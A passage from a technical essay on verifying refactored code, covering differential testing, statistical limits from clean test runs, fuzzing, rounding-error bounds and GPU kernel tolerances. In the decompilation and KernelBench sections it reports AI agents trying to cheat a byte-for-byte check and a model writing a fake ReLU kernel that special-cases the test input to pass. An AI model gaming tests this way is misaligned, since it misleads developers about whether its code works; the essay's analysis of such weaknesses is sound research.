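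Most of the improvement came from giving the model information about how to reach the changed code. Adding only that information to Testora raised its count to 330, while adding only the coverage feedback raised it to 261. One pull request to Keras, a machine-learning library, changed a single line, and every test from Testora crashed because the model lacked the information needed to import the function.

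Developers intended most of these changes to alter behavior, so the 80% is not a fault rate or the share of bad refactorings that DiffTestGen would catch. Among the 70 pull requests where only DiffTestGen found a difference, a classifier flagged seven as possible regressions, and Hu and colleagues confirmed five of them by hand.

A clean result from DiffTestGen doesn't rule out a change in behavior. It found no differences in 89 pull requests, but the two Testora runs found differences in 20 of those. DiffTestGen can also miss an effect that a test doesn't print, such as a file written incorrectly. The experiment covered only changes to at most three source files, averaging 12 changed lines, so it provides no evidence about refactorings as large as those in *CodeTaste*.

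### What a run with no differences proves

Under the right conditions, a clean run puts an upper limit on how often the two versions differ. Suppose a fraction p of all inputs makes them differ. If a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution, the chance that none of them reveals a difference is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the two versions show no differences on 3,000 inputs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that they differ on fewer than about one input in a thousand. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no differences would be below 5%.

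A limit of one error in a thousand may not be good enough, because a shop that handles a million orders a day could still send up to 1,000 wrong invoices daily. The tester would need about three million random draws without a mismatch to bring the limit down to one in a million.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. Suppose the candidate mishandles every refund, and refunds make up one in 50 orders in production but only one in 100,000 from the test generator. A run of 3,000 generated orders then has a 97% chance of being clean, even though the candidate gets 2% of real orders wrong, which is twenty times the supposed limit.

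A random sample of production requests comes closest to meeting the conditions. But requests from the same customer or the same morning tend to be similar, so 3,000 of them provide less information than 3,000 spread over a year.

Inputs from a coverage-guided fuzzer don't meet the conditions for the 3/n limit. The fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so the draws are not independent, and their distribution shifts as the fuzzer runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and point out that the probability of discovering a specific error rises over time. This makes fuzzers better at finding faults, but it leaves no fixed rate for 3/n to limit. Tests aimed at a change are useful because they target it, but that also means they aren't random draws. DiffTestGen wrote about 34 such tests per pull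 request, and even 34 random draws would give an upper limit of only 9%.

The number of inputs can also be misleading because the two versions may differ only on rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes most of a program's behaviors as rare, like most insect species in a rain forest. Böhme reports that Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. If the two versions differed only when a 64-bit number had one particular value, random guessing at that rate would take about 5,000 years on average to hit it.

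Coverage guidance helps if the program checks the number one piece at a time, because each correct piece leads to new code and the fuzzer can build on it. If the program compares all 64 bits at once, a partly correct guess reaches no new code. Some fuzzers get around this by copying the expected value out of the comparison, but that fails if the program scrambles the input first, as when checking a password.

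Böhme suggests borrowing a method from ecology. An ecologist who keeps catching species for the first time knows that many more remain unseen. The method estimates the chance that the next input will show a new behavior by dividing the number of behaviors seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. If 100,000 inputs are run and 40 paths through the program are each taken only once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 40/100,000, or 0.04%. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces this estimator to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

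The estimate also assumes independent draws, but Böhme found that it worked reasonably well for AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer, in runs on six programs totaling 8.2 months. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, have since developed an estimator with about a fifth of the error. They calculate that a tester who stops once the estimated risk falls below a set threshold would waste seven times more time with the older estimator than with theirs.

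Both estimators predict what the fuzzer's next input will do, but not what a user's next request will do, because user requests come from a different distribution. A tester can fuzz to look for differences between the versions and separately run a random sample of production requests through both to estimate how often users would encounter one.

### Checking without a trusted reference

Metamorphic testing can help when the two versions disagree and nobody knows which is right, or when the old version can't run on the new inputs. It checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs relate to each other as expected, without knowing the correct output for any of them.

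A simple loop and math.fsum() give very different totals for six nearly canceling numbers from Python's tutorial. The order of the numbers shouldn't affect their total, but reversing the list changes the loop's answer from −0.00516 to +0.00516, while math.fsum() gives exactly the same answer as before. This shows that the loop is unreliable on this input, even if we don't know the true sum.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than matching a good reference. A function that always returned zero would also give the same answer for any ordering of the list. Testers therefore combine several relations. Requiring that doubling every number doubles the sum would not catch the zero function, but requiring that appending a 1 to the list raises the sum by 1 would. In floating-point code, these relations often hold only approximately and need their own tolerance.

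### Rebuilding games from their binaries

In the autumn of 2026, hobbyists used coding agents to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, with the original game as the reference. Players usually have only a game's binary, the machine code that the processor runs. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the goal of "matching" decompilation is to write source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original when built with the original compiler and settings. An agent can check for a match as often as needed without a person grading the work.

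Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take volunteers years. On October 15, the community site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had "broken" the community side of decompilation (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). TechSpot points out that many of the AI agents' recent successes built on five or six years of volunteers' work.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) shows how much the check itself contributed to one project, a three-month effort to decompile a first-person shooter with a team of agents. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They decompiled about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but it was "semantically wrong", with invented logic, missing logic and incorrect data types throughout.

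The reviewing agent had the original game to compare against, but Heumann had never defined what counted as correct. The goals also included modernizing the code, so some deviations were legitimate. When a coding agent explained a deviation in a comment, the reviewing agent tended to accept it without checking against the original. Heumann then postponed the modernization and added an automatic pass-or-fail check.

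Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009). At first, the agents tried to cheat the new byte-for-byte check. By October, the rebuilt code contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original exactly.

A byte-for-byte match of the complete program is stronger evidence than any number of test runs, because identical machine code with identical data behaves identically on every input. The check also needs no test inputs. However, a function can fail to match and still do the same thing, so the 83% is not an estimate of how much of the game works correctly.

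If an agent reports that it has only renamed local variables in a C program, compiling both versions and comparing the bytes can confirm in seconds that behavior is unchanged. Such renaming usually leaves the machine code the same when the compiler omits debugging information. Most refactorings change the compiled program, so they can't pass this check.

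## How far apart can two correct versions of a numerical program be?

Rounding-error analysis gives an upper limit on how much a correct program's output can change when a rewrite reorders or regroups its arithmetic. The limit depends on the precision, the number of operations and the size of the numbers. A tester can use it as the tolerance τ(x) instead of guessing one.

The standard example is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. Matrix multiplication consists of dot products, so the same bound applies to much of scientific computing and machine learning.

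### A worst-case bound for the dot product

The rounding rule given earlier for sums applies to every basic operation. If fl(z) is the rounded value of an exact result z, then

fl(z) = z(1 + ε), where |ε| ≤ u

In 32-bit (single-precision) arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The formula does not cover results that are too large for the format, or so close to zero that the format cannot hold them at full precision.

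For a dot product s of three pairs, added from left to right, every multiplication contributes a factor (1 + ε). Every addition contributes a factor (1 + δ), which applies to everything added so far. The computed result ŝ is therefore

ŝ = x₁y₁(1 + ε₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) + x₂y₂(1 + ε₂)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) + x₃y₃(1 + ε₃)(1 + δ₃)

With n pairs, no product goes through more than n roundings: one when the computer multiplies, and at most n − 1 as the total grows. The n factors together can be at most (1 + u)ⁿ, which is no larger than 1/(1 − nu) if nu is less than 1. So they change each product by a relative amount of at most

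γₙ = nu/(1 − nu)

Adding up the largest possible changes gives the worst-case bound:

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ Σ|xᵢyᵢ|

For n = 4,096 in 32-bit arithmetic, n × u is 2¹² × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. If the absolute values of the products add up to 1,000, the error is at most about 0.24.

The bound holds for any order of addition, so it covers a candidate version that reorders the sum. The bound falls to about 0.0008 if the candidate adds neighboring products in pairs, then adds the pair totals in pairs, and so on, because each product then goes through only 13 roundings instead of up to 4,096.

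In 16-bit half precision, where u is 2⁻¹¹, nu is 2 and the formula gives no bound. Programs still compute useful dot products of this length in half precision, which suggests the worst case is rare.

### Why the error is usually much smaller

An error near the worst case requires almost every rounding error to be as large as possible and to push the result in the same direction. Rounding errors usually have mixed signs and partly cancel, much as the numbers of heads and tails in 4,096 coin flips typically differ by about 64, the square root of 4,096.

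Numerical analysts have long replaced n with √n as a rule of thumb. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, proved a version of it for several common computations, assuming that the rounding errors are independent and have mean zero. For the dot product, their result replaces γₙ with a constant of about λ√n·u. The tester chooses λ, and the bound holds with a probability of at least about

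1 − 2n·exp(−λ²/2)

For n = 4,096 in 32-bit arithmetic, √n·u is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. A probability of 99% requires a λ of about 5.2, which makes the constant 2 × 10⁻⁵. In the example where the products' absolute values add up to 1,000, the error bound falls from 0.24 to 0.02.

Even this is usually larger than necessary. Higham and Mary found that λ = 1 was enough in all but one of 5,000 runs on random vectors with entries between 0 and 1. They also tested matrix factorization, the first step in solving a system of linear equations, on 1,139 matrices from real applications. The errors exceeded the λ = 1 bound for only two of them.

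The assumptions can fail, and Higham and Mary give two examples. In a dot product of 100 million nonnegative pairs, the running total grows so large that adding a small product doesn't change it. The errors then all have the same sign, and after about a million terms the total error grows faster than the bound. In half precision, this happens at around 10,000 terms. The other example uses vectors whose entries are all equal, so the program adds the same product each time and often makes the same rounding error many times in a row.

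*Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Bhola and Duraisamy, 2024) derives a bound that allows rounding errors to have a nonzero mean, and shows that the bound can grow faster than √n. *Stochastic Rounding and its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* (Connolly, Higham and Mary, 2020) proves that the mean-zero assumption does hold for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely.

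Ordinary rounding is deterministic, so if a program always adds in the same order, repeated runs on the same input will either all meet a 99% bound or all miss it. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) presents numoracle, a tool that derives tolerances for GPU kernels, and therefore includes a mode that does not assume that rounding errors have a mean of zero.

### From one version's error to the difference between two

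Suppose that the reference version returns ŝ₁ with an error of at most B₁, and the candidate returns ŝ₂ with an error of at most B₂. Both approximate the same exact value s, so

|ŝ₁ − ŝ₂| ≤ |ŝ₁ − s| + |s − ŝ₂| ≤ B₁ + B₂

The two versions differ most when one result is too high and the other too low. If both compute the dot product of 4,096 pairs with a simple loop, each has a worst-case error bound of 0.24, so correct results can differ by up to 0.49. With the probabilistic bounds, the limit falls to 0.04, and both bounds hold with a probability of at least 98%. Running the reference in double precision reduces its error bound, B₁, to less than a billionth, which cuts the worst-case tolerance almost in half.

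If two versions differ by more than B₁ + B₂, the sum of their worst-case bounds, at least one isn't computing this dot product in the stated precision. A smaller difference doesn't prove that both are right. The products in this example have an average size of 0.24, so a candidate that skips one would often pass with a tolerance of 0.49 but usually fail with the probabilistic tolerance of 0.04.

These bounds also assume that both versions would agree in exact arithmetic. A candidate that stops an iterative calculation earlier, or keeps fewer terms of an infinite series, adds an approximation error that higher precision cannot remove. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping rounding error, approximation error and sensitivity to the inputs separate. Rounding analysis can't determine how much approximation error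 to allow in a refactoring, so someone has to set that limit.

### Cancellation and conditioning

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0. Neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. A refactoring that computes (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 instead gives the right answer, 1.

The addition made a relative error of 10⁻⁸, well within u, and the subtraction was exact. But the subtraction removed the large part that the two numbers had in common, so the small error became a 100% error in the answer. Numerical analysts call this cancellation.

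Dividing the dot-product bound by the size of the true result shows when this happens:

|ŝ − s| / |s| ≤ γₙ · Σ|xᵢyᵢ| / |Σxᵢyᵢ|

The fraction on the right is a condition number, which measures how strongly small relative changes in the inputs can affect the result. It is 1 when all the products have the same sign, and about 2 × 10⁸ for the sum above.

The relative error has no fixed limit because the true result can be arbitrarily close to zero while the rounding error depends on the size of the terms. For example, (10⁸ + 4.0001) − 10⁸ − 4 should give about 0.0001. In 32-bit arithmetic the first sum rounds up to 10⁸ + 8, so the final answer is 4, about 40,000 times too large. Changing 4.0001 to 4.00001 makes the relative error ten times larger.

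So if the tolerance is proportional to the output, no value of rtol is safe for all inputs. A tolerance proportional to Σ|xᵢyᵢ| doesn't shrink when terms cancel, and it is easy to calculate by running the same dot product on the absolute values. For (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸, this tolerance allows an error of about 24 from two roundings, so both 0 and 1 are acceptable. A tolerance that much larger than the answer also indicates that 32-bit arithmetic cannot reliably produce even one correct digit here.

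A formula can lose accuracy even when the problem is well conditioned. *Accurate Residues for Floating-Point Debugging* (He and Panchekha, 2026) gives the example √(x + 1) − √x in double precision. For x = 10⁹⁹ it returns 0, although the true value is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁰. The mathematically equivalent expression 1/(√(x + 1) + √x) avoids the subtraction, so it is accurate. As with math.fsum() earlier, a relative tolerance against the old output would reject this improvement.

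### Forward and backward error

The error bounds so far limit the forward error, the distance between the computed result and the exact one. The backward error is the smallest relative change to the inputs that would make the computed result exactly right. For a sum or dot product, the two are related by

relative forward error ≤ condition number × backward error

The computed answer 0 to (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ would be exact if the first 10⁸ were 99,999,999.5 and the second were 100,000,000.5, a relative change of 5 × 10⁻⁹ in each. Multiplying this change by the condition number, 2 × 10⁸, gives the relative forward error of 1, or 100%.

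The dot product always has a small backward error. We can attach each product's rounding factors to xᵢ, which makes ŝ the exact dot product of slightly different inputs, each changed by a relative amount of at most γₙ. If the inputs are measurements from an instrument accurate to one part in a million, a backward error of 5 × 10⁻⁹ is much smaller than the uncertainty already in the data, and two versions that differ by this much may be equally good.

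A tester can also check backward error without a reference output. QR factorization, for example, writes a matrix A as the product of Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and R, which has only zeros below its diagonal. Reversing the signs of a column of Q and the matching row of R leaves their product unchanged, so comparing Q and R with a reference version's output could reject a correct candidate.

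A GPU programming competition in 2026 instead tested whether the factors reproduced A and whether Q had the right form. For an n × n matrix in 32-bit arithmetic, it required

‖R − QᵀA‖ ≤ 20nε‖A‖ and ‖QᵀQ − I‖ ≤ 100nε

where ε is 2⁻²³, I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ measures the size of a matrix by its largest column sum of absolute values. Like the dot-product bound, these tolerances grow with n and with the precision's rounding error, and the first also grows with the size of A.

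Fountoulakis and colleagues ran 1,050 more test cases using the competition's own input generator and the same tolerances. NVIDIA's standard routine passed all of them, so a correct program can meet these tolerances. The winning entry was 107 times faster and had passed every test in the competition, but it failed 155 of the new cases.

### Tools for larger calculations

Working out bounds by hand is slow, so researchers have built tools that bound or estimate rounding error automatically.

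| Method | What the result covers | Cost | Size of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Every input in the stated ranges | From seconds to hours | Up to about 200 operations for FPTaylor and 4 million for Satire, without open-ended loops |
| Shadow execution in higher precision | Only the inputs in that run | From about 2 to several hundred times slower | Whole applications |
| Random perturbation of rounding | Only the inputs tried, as a statistical estimate | Usually 10 or more runs, each slower than normal | Whole applications, including neural networks |

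#### Static analysis

A static tool takes a formula and a range for each input, and computes a bound without running the program. FPTaylor, for example, attaches an unknown error to each operation. For x₁x₂ + x₃, the computed result is

(x₁x₂(1 + e₁) + x₃)(1 + e₂)

If we ignore products of errors, the total error is x₁x₂·e₁ + (x₁x₂ + x₃)·e₂. An optimizer searches for the inputs that make this as large as possible. If each input lies between −1 and 1, the first coefficient is at most 1 and the second at most 2. The bound is therefore 3u, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic, plus a tiny allowance for the products of errors.

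Daisy also needs a range for every input, but it works forward through the calculation, finding a range and an error bound for each intermediate value. Comparing two versions by their bounds can be misleading. *Combining Tools for Optimization and Analysis of Floating-Point Computations* (2018) points out that a rewrite may lower the bound because it reduces the error or only because the new formula is easier to analyze.

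*Satire* (Tirpankar, Das and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) reports that FPTaylor can handle about 200 operations. A dot product of 4,096 pairs has 8,191 operations. The paper's own tool, also called Satire, can analyze expressions with about 4 million operations in about an hour on a desktop computer. It works backward from the output to calculate how strongly each operation's error affects the result, so it doesn't have to trace every path through the formula separately. To reach this size, it ignores numbers very close to zero and products of errors, so its guarantee is slightly weaker than FPTaylor's.

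Satire also handles if-statements, where rounding can make a program take the wrong branch. One of its examples returns 0.1·x₁ if x₁² + x₂² ≤ 10 and 0.2·x₂ otherwise, with both inputs between 0.1 and 5. Within either branch, the error is at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. Satire reports that the output could jump by 0.99 if rounding switches the branch near the boundary. This is an overestimate, since the largest jump on the boundary itself is about 0.62, but a tolerance based on one branch would still reject correct programs near the boundary.

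Static analysis tools are still a poor fit for many codebases because they mostly handle single functions, with little or no support for conditionals and loops. *Floating-Point Usage on GitHub* (Gilot, Wrigstad and Darulova, 2025) examined 447,209 projects and found floating-point code in more than 62% of them. Most of the functions were small, which suits the tools, but conditionals were more common than in the standard benchmark for static analysis.

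Inputs that almost never occur can also largely determine a worst-case bound. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (Tao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbTaylor, which takes a probability distribution for each input and returns a threshold that the error stays below with, say, 99% probability. ProbTaylor starts from FPTaylor's formula and applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average.

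This inequality gives a threshold of 100u when applied directly to x₁x₂ + x₃ with evenly distributed inputs, which is useless because the worst case is only 3u. ProbTaylor applies it to a power of the error, which gives large errors more weight. Using the tenth power lowers the threshold to about 2.8u. That is only slightly below the worst case, but the difference can be large when inputs have a wide range and extreme values are rare, as in GPS data. ProbTaylor is also much faster than PAF, an earlier tool that took more than two hours on one expression with seven operations. ProbTaylor's 99% refers to randomly drawn inputs, so unlike Higham and Mary's bound, it doesn't need the rounding errors to be random. It does need the right input distribution.

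#### Shadow execution

Shadow execution runs the program normally but also calculates a more precise copy of each floating-point value. A large gap between a value and its copy reveals a rounding problem. For example, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0 in 32-bit floating point, while its double-precision copy gives 1.

*NSan* (Courbet, 2021) describes a tool that adds these calculations at compile time. On a simple summation, it slowed 32-bit code by a factor of 2.3 and double-precision code by a factor of 17, compared with 477 for an older tool, FpDebug. Larger programs slowed down more. Courbet's timings for seven optimized benchmark applications work out to slowdowns of 10 to 135 times. NSan also compares the two copies whenever the program tests a condition, which can reveal that rounding has changed which branch the program takes.

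A shadow computation can miss an error if its own precision is too low. For √(x + 1) − √x with x = 10⁹⁹, NSan's 128-bit shadow also loses the added 1 and returns 0, so the tool would give no warning. Other tools use hundreds or thousands of bits, but they slow programs by 100 times or more, according to He and Panchekha. Their own tool, RePo, calculates each operation's rounding error with ordinary floating-point instructions, and reruns the program when a large error has hidden a small one. Earlier tools gave false reports on 14 of 44 scientific workloads. RePo eliminated the false reports on 10 of those 14 and greatly reduced them on another three.

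Running two versions in higher precision can also help explain why they disagree. Suppose a reference and a candidate differ by 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic. In double precision, a difference caused only by rounding should almost disappear, since the unit roundoff is about 500 million times smaller. If the difference stays near 0.01, the versions probably compute different formulas. This test can mislead when a program contains constants tuned to one precision, as many implementations of sine and cosine do, or when a tiny difference changes which branch the program takes.

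#### Random perturbation of rounding

Verificarlo and CADNA round the results of operations up or down at random and measure how much the output varies. Verificarlo adds the random rounding when the program is compiled, and the program must then be run several times. CADNA needs only one run because it keeps three differently rounded copies of each value, but programmers must change the types in their source code.

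With stochastic rounding, 10⁸ + 1 becomes 10⁸ seven times out of eight and 10⁸ + 8 otherwise. Subtracting 10⁸ then gives 0 or 8, and this wide spread shows that the answer is unreliable. But ten runs have a 26% chance (0.875¹⁰) of all giving 0, which would make the answer look stable. The method therefore provides only an estimate, even for a single input.

Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues (2026) report in *Fuzzy PyTorch* that stochastic tools typically need 10 or more runs and have made each run of a neural network 10 to 1,000 times slower. Their version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, was 5 to 60 times faster than Verrou, another such tool, and they used it on models with up to 341 million parameters. Random rounding made the results of some functions, including exponentials and logarithms, badly wrong, so they had to leave those functions unperturbed. The measured variation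 therefore omits any rounding error from those functions.

For a refactoring, a tester can perturb the reference version many times and check whether the candidate's unperturbed output falls within the spread of the results. If it does, rounding could plausibly explain the difference. A wrong formula can also produce output within the spread, especially when cancellation makes the spread wide, so the tester should include well-conditioned inputs, where rounding has little effect and a fault is easier to see.

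## Do the tolerances used in practice catch faults?

Most tests of numerical code use a fixed tolerance picked by hand instead of a derived error bound. The most thorough measurements of how well this works are for GPU kernels, functions that run on a graphics processor in many parallel threads. Language models now write these kernels to replace PyTorch code, which serves as the reference version.

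KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for this task, has 250 problems, from single operations to complete neural networks. Its standard check runs the candidate and the reference on five random inputs, all of the same shape (the same array dimensions). It accepts the candidate if every output element o and the matching reference element r satisfy

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol · |r|

The original check set both atol and rtol to 0.01. Developers use the verdicts to rank models and to reward them during training, so a model can learn to exploit whatever the check misses.

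Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Measuring the Checker*. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. One KernelBench problem applies it to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the correct outputs average about 0.0000025. A kernel that returns only zeros passes because every correct output is within 0.01 of zero.

The test inputs can be as much of a problem as the tolerance. KernelBench draws most of them at random between 0 and 1. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves these inputs unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a "ReLU kernel" that returned the input untouched if it had the same dimensions as the test input, and ran a genuine ReLU otherwise. The kernel passed with a measured speedup of 374 times.

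### Too loose and too strict

The same kind of tolerance can let a serious bug pass one test and make a correct kernel fail another. Shi, whose numoracle tool derives tolerances for GPU kernels, found both problems in widely used libraries.

A kernel in vLLM, a library for running language models, used the wrong memory offset and corrupted the output for some sequences. Its test set both atol and rtol to 0.5 for most configurations and compared only a small part of the output. The developers who fixed the bug also cut the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01. A test in Liger-Kernel, a library of kernels for training language models, still sets atol to 10,000.

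False alarms often arise because the reference is less accurate than the kernel. Many kernels store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. In one Liger calculation, the double-precision answer was about 0.00146491. The kernel returned 0.00146484, but PyTorch's bfloat16 reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. PyTorch's default tolerances therefore rejected the kernel, as they did in 24% of Shi's main runs of correct Liger kernels. Running the reference in double precision avoids this problem.

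No single tolerance suits every input, either. Shi took correct versions of one normalization kernel, which divides each row of an array by the row's typical size, and measured the smallest tolerance at which all of them matched the PyTorch reference. Random numbers from a bell curve needed a tolerance of 0.00625. Rows of numbers close to zero needed 0.125, 20 times as much, because dividing by a tiny size magnifies rounding errors. A tolerance wide enough for the second group will miss many faults in the first. With a double-precision reference, the tolerance needed still depends on the kind of input, but a different kind needs the largest.

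Developers tend to respond to this by loosening their tests. Shi estimated about 2.5 loosenings for every tightening in the histories of 11 kernel libraries. Some of the loosenings were surely justified. But a false alarm interrupts somebody's work and a missed fault doesn't, so developers face more pressure to loosen tests than to tighten them.

### Which faults get through

Researchers can measure how many faults a check misses by planting faults in correct programs. Each altered copy, called a mutant, has one deliberate fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Du and colleagues generated 10,303 mutants from correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems. They kept the 7,384 for which they found at least one valid input that exposed the fault, so every remaining mutant was detectable in principle.

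KernelBench's own check missed 16.9% of them, or about one in six. The rate depended heavily on the type of fault:

| Type of fault | Example | Mutants | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | + changed to − | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two array axes swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Ties broken the wrong way | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Bounds check deleted | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Threads no longer wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
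| Precision | Sum kept in 16 bits instead of 32 | 271 | 78.6% |

The figure for precision faults is high because storing a result in 16-bit half precision causes a relative error of at most about 0.0005, well within the tolerance of 0.01. Unless later steps magnify the error, the check can detect the fault only when a number exceeds the format's maximum of about 65,500. Random inputs between 0 and 1 rarely produce numbers that large.

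The overall 16.9% is not an estimate of the share of real bugs the check misses, because arithmetic mutants make up almost half of the total and a model's mistakes may have a different mix. As a first test of realism, Du and colleagues had a model write 60 optimized kernels, but only three were wrong, which is too few to conclude much.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) gives an example of a boundary fault in a softmax kernel that processes each row in fixed-size blocks. If a row doesn't fill the last block, the kernel should fill the empty places with minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total, but the faulty kernel fills them with zeros, which do add something. The fault has no effect on rows of 256 numbers, because they fill the block exactly, but rows of 3 numbers give wrong answers. The kernel passed all ten tests with ordinary shapes but failed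 13 of 30 when the tests also included awkward shapes.

Sarkar planted nine such faults, modeled on known mistakes by language models, and reports that a fixed-shape check accepted all nine kernels. Varying the shapes and comparing with a double-precision reference caught all nine, with no false alarms on 15 correct kernels. The fixed-shape result is doubtful as a description of standard checks. One of the nine kernels leaves out a factor of 0.5, so it returns double the right answer, which for an input of 1 is an error of 0.84. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapted a check with five random inputs and tolerances of 0.01 to the same collection, which by then had ten faulty kernels, and the check caught all ten.

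### More inputs or better inputs

Li and colleagues also tested 838 kernels published by earlier projects, all written by language models for KernelBench problems. A check with five random inputs accepted 548. Using 32 random inputs instead raised the number of kernels caught only from 177 to 179.

Changing the kind of input made a much larger difference. The researchers' full suite uses up to 32 runs with zeros, very large and very small numbers, negative numbers, and other number formats. Of the 548 accepted kernels, 136 (25%) failed this suite in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In one case, the candidate overwrote its input array and the reference did not, a difference that appears only if the input contains a negative number.

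Another 362 kernels failed only in 16-bit formats, nearly all because they would not run on 16-bit input, and nobody had established that they should. Adding the two groups would give a failure rate of 91%, but most of that would reflect disagreement about which inputs the kernels should accept. The 25% may also include some false alarms, because the full suite rejected seven of the 16 correct kernels in Sarkar's collection, all on numbers close to the largest the format can hold.

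Harsh inputs can cause false alarms when terms cancel, as in the earlier dot-product examples. Du and colleagues summed 4,096 terms of mixed sign, which mostly canceled and left a small result. When they scaled the inputs up by a factor of about 300, a correct kernel exceeded the tolerance. Terms of the same sign could be far larger without causing a false alarm. The team also rebuilt Sarkar's input generator from its published description, and tests with the rebuilt version rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar's own tests had no false alarms, so the rebuilt version may be harsher than the original. Either way, a new test input should be tried on a known-correct program before it is used to reject a candidate.

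With this precaution, a few well-chosen inputs are enough to catch most faults. Du and colleagues combined one random input with one selected for each problem. The pair detected 98.0% of the mutants, compared with 83.1% for the five random inputs, and 94.8% of the mutants that had not been used to choose the inputs.

Choosing those inputs required a set of mutants, which most projects don't have. A language model can do part of this work. Du and colleagues asked one to write inputs that would expose 1,154 mutants the official check had missed. It exposed 43% of them when told only that the tests might miss subtle bugs. It exposed 61% when given a list of fault types and safe input sizes, though it also had more attempts. Showing it examples of the mutated code instead gave 57%, apparently because it concentrated on those examples.

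### Should the tolerance be tighter?

*KernelBench-Verified* changes both the inputs and the tolerance. It runs each kernel on the original inputs and on copies multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative copy catches the fake ReLU. The others catch a normalization kernel that computes variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which can lose precision when the two are nearly equal. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but 0.236 on the copy multiplied by 3.

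For 32-bit arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.001. They estimate that correct parallel sums can differ by about u√N ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴, where u is the unit roundoff and N is the number of terms. They argue that a tolerance of 0.0001 would bias the results. It could reject correct kernels, and only kernels that pass count toward the benchmark's speed scores.

The estimate is reasonable for very long sums. Since u is 2⁻²⁴, or 5.96 × 10⁻⁸, an error of 6 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to about 100 million terms. For the 393,216 terms in the softmax problem, the same formula gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, so a tolerance of 0.001 is about 27 times larger than necessary. A benchmark that uses one tolerance for every problem has to set it high enough for the problem with the largest rounding error.

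Du and colleagues found that adding new inputs and tightening the tolerance raised the share of mutants detected by 8.5 percentage points, with 4.0 from the inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance. In Li and colleagues' study of 668 kernels that had already failed some test, however, the full test suite caught the same 661 whether the 32-bit tolerance was 0.01 or 0.0001. The tighter tolerance did help when they used only five random inputs, raising the number caught from 109 to 160.

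The two studies probably reached different results because they tried different inputs. One study multiplied arrays by a constant, which never changes their shape or format and so cannot reveal most boundary faults. In the other study, many kernels failed because they did not run, and no tolerance affects that kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed on purpose, because writing a kernel for one known shape is a legitimate way to make it faster. For a refactoring, the shapes to test are the ones that callers of the old code can pass.

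#### Setting the tolerance from past runs

Another option is to base the tolerance on the errors a correct kernel usually makes. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) records the largest error in each run of a correct kernel and sets the absolute tolerance (atol) to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors, separately for each operation and number format. For one attention kernel in half precision, this reduced the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184.

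The new tolerances caught 2,034 of 2,467 runs of faulty kernels (82.4%), up from 1,805 (73.2%). False alarms rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 runs of correct kernels. But Sarkar counted the false alarms on the same runs used to set the tolerances, and left testing on new runs for future work.

Shi has since tried the method on new runs. When runs from the study's three libraries were compared with the PyTorch reference, it rejected between 31% and 41% of the correct ones, and at least 90% when the input rows were close to zero. A percentile of past errors is a poor guide to the errors on inputs unlike the past ones. In a refactoring, the old version can supply plenty of correct runs, but the new version may round in different places and have a different typical error.

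### A tolerance for each output

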